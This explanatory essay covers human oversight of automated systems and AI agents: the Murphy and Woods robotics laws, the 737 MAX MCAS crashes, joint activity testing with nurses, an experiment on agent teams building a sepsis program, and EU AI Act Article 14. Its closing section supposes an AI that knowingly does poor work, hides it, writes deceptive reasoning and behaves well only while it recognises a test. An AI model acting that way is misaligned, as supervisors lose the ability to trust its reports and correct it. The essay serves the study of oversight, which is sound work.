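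Kaber later proposed a reasonable compromise, in which designers would use levels early on to list possible ways of dividing the work, then turn to other methods for the details. One such method is "coactive design", which Matthew Johnson, a co-author of the myths article, helped to develop. It examines how people and machines depend on each other in each activity. Levels are also a quick way to tell a driver who has to watch the road. But they are a poor guide to what engineers should build next, because a higher level isn't necessarily a better design. Describing machines by their self-sufficiency and self-directedness instead has a similar weakness, because both also run from low to high, and a machine's place on either scale changes with the task.

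### The laws of responsible robotics

If people decide how much freedom a machine has, they are also responsible for what it does with that freedom. Woods had made this argument in 2009 with Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University. They objected to the popular habit of judging robots by the three laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, and proposed three laws of their own. In paraphrase, the two sets are:

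| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| **First law** | A robot must not harm people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing. | People must not deploy a robot unless the human-robot system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. |
| **Second law** | A robot must obey people, unless this breaks the first law. | A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles. |
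| **Third law** | A robot must protect itself, unless this breaks the other laws. | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and keep to the other laws. |

Asimov's laws assume *functional morality*, in which the robot understands enough to make moral decisions itself. Murphy and Woods prefer to start from *operational morality*, which links a robot's actions to the decisions of the people who design, sell, deploy and supervise it. They argue that a robot is legally a product, so after an accident people look for whoever built it badly, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it.

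Murphy and Woods's first law puts duties on people. Robots should carry data recorders, and their developers should have safety plans and checklists. Developers can't predict exactly when a robot will lose its radio signal, but they know it sometimes will, so unpredictability doesn't excuse building a robot with no safe response. Murphy and Woods complain that some research groups preferred asking for forgiveness to asking for permission. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon University team set out to cross the United States in a self-driving vehicle without getting all the permits, and had to stop in Kansas.

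Holding people responsible doesn't guarantee that the right people answer for an accident. Elish (2019) discusses a self-driving test car that killed someone. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges. Murphy and Woods expected society to look for a responsible person, but it may settle on the one nearest the machine instead of those who decided how it would work. Murphy and Woods's first law would at least require investigators to examine the decision to deploy.

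The second law is easiest to judge by considering an order from someone without authority. Suppose a visitor tells a hospital robot that is delivering medicines to open its drawer. Asimov's robot must obey unless it can foresee that someone will come to harm. A robot that follows Murphy and Woods's law can politely refuse and send the visitor to a nurse, without having to predict what the visitor would do with the drugs.

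But if the same visitor shouts "Stop!" because a child has run in front of the robot, it should obey at once. A role therefore can't be a simple rank. The designer has to decide which requests each kind of person may make, and should let everyone make some requests, such as an emergency stop. The robot must also know who is speaking. AI agents have a similar problem when they read an email or a web page that contains instructions from a stranger. The law is right that the agent should treat the text as information and not as an order from the user, but it doesn't help the agent tell the two apart.

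The third law concerns when a robot should act alone and when it should give up control. Murphy and Woods compare a remotely operated robot without reflexes to an astronaut on another planet who must ask mission control for permission to duck. They want robots to have reflexes, which a person may be unable to override in some emergencies because the robot has to act faster than anyone could. Designers should also work out beforehand which situations require the robot to give up control, because a sudden handover to someone who hasn't been following events is dangerous. A robot that can act alone therefore needs more skill in working with people.

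### What AI progress has changed

Some of the arguments of 2009 and 2013 relied on technical limits that no longer exist. Murphy and Woods called open-ended conversation with machines elusive and noted that commercial face recognition was disappointing even when people stood still. By 2026, people routinely hold long conversations with AI models and unlock their phones by face recognition. Bradshaw and colleagues expected that even the brightest machines would stay limited in generality "for the foreseeable future", and wrote that most could handle only fixed tasks and goals. Their forecast has failed with respect to reasoning, since users now give a single AI model new tasks in ordinary language, and it can write software, prove mathematical theorems and operate a computer.

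"Literal-minded" also needs a narrower meaning, because machines can now sometimes question their picture of a situation. An AI agent that receives an odd instruction can ask whether the user meant it. But it can still be wrong without noticing. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may delete real records, even if it reasons well about everything else. The contrast between machines and people is weaker than it was in 1950, but someone still has to notice such errors.

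Woods has long rejected the idea that better technology will eliminate brittleness. His lecture abstract *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* says that since 1987 people have played down his warnings about brittleness because they expected the next advance to overcome it. It cites the loss of Columbia and the collapse of the Texas energy supply as evidence that brittleness persists. These examples support his general theory, but they are weak evidence about AI because neither was mainly a failure of an autonomous machine. Doyle's Catch holds up better because it concerns how developers choose their tests. A more capable system may cope with more unplanned conditions, but an impressive demonstration still doesn't show how many.

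The claim about responsibility never depended on machines' limitations. Murphy and Woods described accountability as a cycle in which people expect to have to explain their decisions and to face consequences if the explanation is inadequate. An AI model can now produce an explanation, but that doesn't make it liable for damages. Greater capability alone would not change this, but legislators could by giving machines a legal status like that of companies, a possibility Murphy and Woods allowed for.

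Coordination is also still necessary wherever people share the work or are affected by its results. Conversation makes coordination easier, since a person can ask an agent what it has done and tell it to change course. If a machine does a whole job and nobody else's work depends on how it does it, there is much less to coordinate, and the case for full autonomy is stronger.

Progress has most changed the balance between a machine's ability and its freedom. A company may have been sensible to require approval for every step in 2013, but if it applies the same rule to a far more capable system, it may now rely on that system too little. The opposite mistake is to assume that success at one task justifies freedom in another. To avoid both, the company needs evidence of how the machine performs on the particular work, including the cases it handles badly, and of whether staff can recognise those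 cases in time.

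## Human oversight of AI

People who supervise a machine have to recognise its mistakes in time and correct them, and some machines make both tasks very hard. In a 2024 article, Woods and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, called the worst kind "wrong, strong, and silent". Such a machine is wrong about its situation, strong enough to act on its mistake without permission, and silent about what it is doing. People have time to reject a machine's advice, and they have a chance to object if a powerful machine shows what it will do next, but with this kind of machine they may learn of a mistake only from its effects.

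Developers can't guarantee that a literal-minded machine will always be right, so one remedy, *observability*, addresses its silence, and another, *redirectability*, addresses its strength. Observability is how easily a supervisor can see what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Redirectability is how easily the supervisor can change what it is doing without taking over entirely. A navigation app is observable if it shows the whole route and the reason for a detour, and redirectable if the driver can rule out one road and keep the rest of the directions. Redirectability is of little use without observability, because a driver who can't see the route won't know which road to rule out.

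### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft carried MCAS, software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing added it so the new model would handle like the previous one. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct the first crash, Lion Air flight 610, from the pilots' point of view.

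A faulty sensor on the left side misread the angle at which the wings met the air. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an imminent stall. Alerts soon indicated that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, and the crew had to work out which side was correct. When they retracted the flaps, they unknowingly armed MCAS, which began to push the nose down. The captain used a thumb switch to bring the nose back up each time. After 21 successive activations, the captain handed control to the first officer, who didn't correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

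The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, and it did not behave as their knowledge of the aircraft would have led them to expect. If the autopilot pushes the nose of a 737 down, the pilot can stop it by pulling back on the column, which trips a switch under the floor. Boeing's design disabled that switch while MCAS was active. A pilot who felt the nose drop could not predict whether pulling back would help, because that depended on which system was moving the tail.

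The crews could interrupt MCAS with the thumb switch, but only until it activated again, and there was a procedure for disabling it. The Ethiopian crew had supposedly learned about MCAS and refreshed their training in that procedure, but they also lost control. An off switch isn't enough if people must first diagnose the fault under stress. Barshi and colleagues suggest making the active mode obvious to the crew and, while engineers can still change the design, comparing what the machine does with what pilots will believe it is doing.

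Engineers could also have removed this hazard by having software compare the readings from the aircraft's two sensors. Observability and redirectability matter most for the faults that engineers do not remove.

### Testing people and AI together

Tests of a machine by itself can't reveal this kind of confusion. Ohio State's Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab, which Michael Rayo directs, has therefore been developing joint activity testing since 2020. Testers have people work through realistic cases with an AI's help. They choose some cases that the AI handles well, some that it handles moderately and some that it handles badly, and look at people's performance on each group of cases separately.

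Dane Morey, Rayo and Woods published a test of this kind on nursing in 2025. The study included 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, while most of the lab's earlier studies had 20 to 30 people, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both. Every condition included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

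Morey, Rayo and Woods report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured each change in concern against the gap between emergencies and other patients in unaided ratings. Suppose that unaided concern averages 7 for emergencies and 3 for the others, a gap of 4. A gain of 60% then moves each score by 2.4 in the right direction, and a loss of 120% moves it by 4.8 in the wrong one:

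| Patient | No AI | Accurate prediction | Misleading prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 7 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Not an emergency | 3 | 0.6 | 7.8 |

With the misleading predictions, these nurses would worry more about stable patients than about emergencies. Even a 96% loss would reduce concern for an emergency to about 3.2, almost the same as for an ordinary patient.

An average would hide the loss. If 90 of every 100 predictions produced the 60% gain and the other ten produced the 120% loss, the average would be a 42% gain, and a hospital that saw only that figure would probably buy the tool.

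The annotations barely helped. They made no significant difference when participants also had the prediction, and alone they had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker. Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar, had swept everything else away. This is awkward for a simple view of observability, because participants still followed the bar when the prediction was bad, although the evidence against it was on the screen, sometimes with annotations pointing to it.

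*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for better designs. One is to make the technology no more assertive than it needs to be, a rule the red bar arguably broke. Another is to show data in context. A marathon runner's resting heart rate can be low enough to set off a hospital alarm, and a display that shows the runner's normal rate lets a nurse see that the threshold is wrong for this patient, without the machine having to detect its own mistake. Jalaeian and colleagues drew the rules from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners, but that feedback concerned how usable the rules were, not whether they lead to better decisions. Rayo accepts that a design that follows them still needs testing with people.

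The nurse study is limited because nearly all the participants were students, they rated past cases without being able to examine the patient, and they used one kind of tool. Morey, Rayo and Woods respond that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to settle this. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the AI had low confidence, its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when it was right. When it was wrong, 61% of participants still adopted its suggestion, but on average AI help did not leave people less accurate than they were without it. In both experiments, people were poor at telling when the AI was wrong, but the amount of harm this caused differed.

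Joint activity testing is slower and more expensive than an automated benchmark, and it can't cover every situation. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore warn against simply patching the failures a test finds, because other failures will remain and a patch can introduce new ones. They prefer to use the results to help staff recognise and recover from failures.

### From cockpits to AI agents

An airliner has many automated systems that act and affect one another, so it is a closer model for a group of AI agents than the nurses' single advisory tool. In 2025, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents, tracing how mismatches between the crew, the automation and the actual situation developed and how people resolved them. Woods summarises the findings in a set of slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025).

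Some automated systems counteracted the crew's attempts to recover. Others compensated for a fault in a neighbouring system, which could hide the problem while the aircraft moved into a state that was harder to recover from. Safeguards also failed, and false alerts could prompt the wrong action. Connections between systems spread faults and could turn apparently independent backups into a single point of failure. Crews were sometimes unsure which system had authority over what, and control could return to them late and abruptly. Even so, crews were central to resolving these problems, by changing which systems were active and what each was doing.

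Because the researchers chose events that had gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, their findings show what can happen but not how often the automation handled similar disturbances well. One theme that applies directly to AI is that people need new kinds of observability when they monitor automation that is itself monitoring other automation. A company has this problem when one AI model reviews another's work and the human supervisor sees only the verdict.

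Woods makes five proposals for AI agents, which an invented example can illustrate. An online shop uses one agent to restart failed servers and another to block attacks. After an outage, thousands of customers reconnect at once, and the second agent misclassifies the traffic as an attack.

- Investigators should study how each agent's behaviour helped or hindered, not only which component failed first.
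- Staff need ways to change the whole arrangement of agents as events develop, for example by suspending blocking during a restart.
- "What's Next" diagrams should show what each agent is about to do, so that an engineer sees the block coming.
- Agents and people should adapt before they reach saturation.
- Developers should test how well agents and people coordinate when something disrupts their work.

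The proposals are sensible, but most are still at the research stage. Woods says that What's Next diagrams exist only as custom examples, without scalable tools. He adds that the people who now manage such arrangements get minimal support, and that developers are "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". His leading example is the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025, in which one breakdown disabled many apparently unrelated services. The outage shows how far a fault can spread through connected systems, but not that AI agents will make such faults more common.

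### Responsibility in teams of agents

An experiment with teams of AI agents gives firmer evidence. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

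In some runs, one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the difference was five points or less. But on a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a single agent's results, or from the team's results on another task.

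Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data or to fix a harm they discovered. These differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was weaker in the news task. Critics of the substitution myth would recognise the problem, because dividing the work created a new task of checking the whole, which nobody had been assigned.

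The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, one coding agent with authority to change any part of the program. The specification made the agents more cautious, and the lead made it more likely that someone would test the whole program and fix it. A group chat helped only some models. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for safety.

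This makes Woods's general call for coordination more specific by identifying who should act and what authority they need. However, the experiment covered only Claude models and had no human supervisors. It also used the single agent's choices as the standard, and safer programs were necessarily more expensive.

### What supervisors need, and what the law requires

Adding a person to such a team helps only if that person can follow the team's work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, argues that supervisors need to know the system's abilities and limits, observe what it does, control its behaviour, and have the chance to intervene in time. The report says developers concentrate on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, which supervisors need in order to tell when to press a pause button.

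Keeping records does not by itself make an agent observable. Passi and Singh describe five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking only the answer does not make an agent observable either. In a biology laboratory they observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all, and by chance the result was close enough to pass.

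A researcher in the same laboratory had a more practical check for a different task. He plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks, so he could see at a glance whether the analysis had gone badly wrong. The plot would still look plausible if every label were off by one video frame. This evidence comes from a single laboratory, but it suggests that good observability depends on an expert knowing which few signs to look for.

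Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require some of this for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

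The EU postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Article 14 of the AI Act covers observability and redirectability without using those terms. It is weakest on automation bias. Morey, Rayo and Woods object in AI Frontiers that it calls for oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. The nurses struggled because they couldn't tell good predictions from bad ones, and a warning about over-reliance would not have shown them which to reject. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, adds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

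The criticism is fair, but regulators could still make good use of the article. It requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, and a joint activity test would be one of the better ways to prove that they can. The article does not require such a test, so a provider might try to comply by providing only a manual, a warning and a stop button.

Oversight also depends on the organisation that uses the system. Passi and Singh want employers to give supervisors time, training and authority, and to secure access to the records of any incident. Without these, a supervisor risks taking the blame, like the safety driver in Elish's example. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats a manager's responsibility for a system as nominal if the manager can neither understand nor change it.

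### Objections to human oversight

Human intervention can make a reliable machine's results worse. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. The combination brought gains where the AI was no better than the people, but such cases should become rarer as AI improves.

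Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. If a supervisor corrects 30 of them but also overrules 60 decisions that were right, the total rises to 80 mistakes.

This count gives every mistake equal weight. If the 30 corrected mistakes would have killed patients and the 60 new ones only cause delays, the supervisor is well worth having. A team that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than people alone. But the objection holds where the AI's mistakes do little harm and people can't spot them. In those cases, supervisors would do more good by deciding where to use the AI and checking samples of its work than by approving every decision.

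A different objection is that Woods's idea of a literal-minded machine covers only mistakes. An AI model that knowingly does poor work and hides it may understand the situation well, including what its supervisor can see. Passi and Singh note that the reasoning that AI models write out to explain their actions can be incomplete, wrong or deceptive.

Supervisors then can't rely on the agent's own account for observability. They need evidence it doesn't control, such as logs it can't edit or results from someone else rerunning its experiment. Joint activity tests are also less informative, because a model that recognised the test could work properly until the test ended. Redirectability is still useful, since a company can withdraw an agent's permissions whatever the reason for its bad work, but someone has to notice the bad work first.
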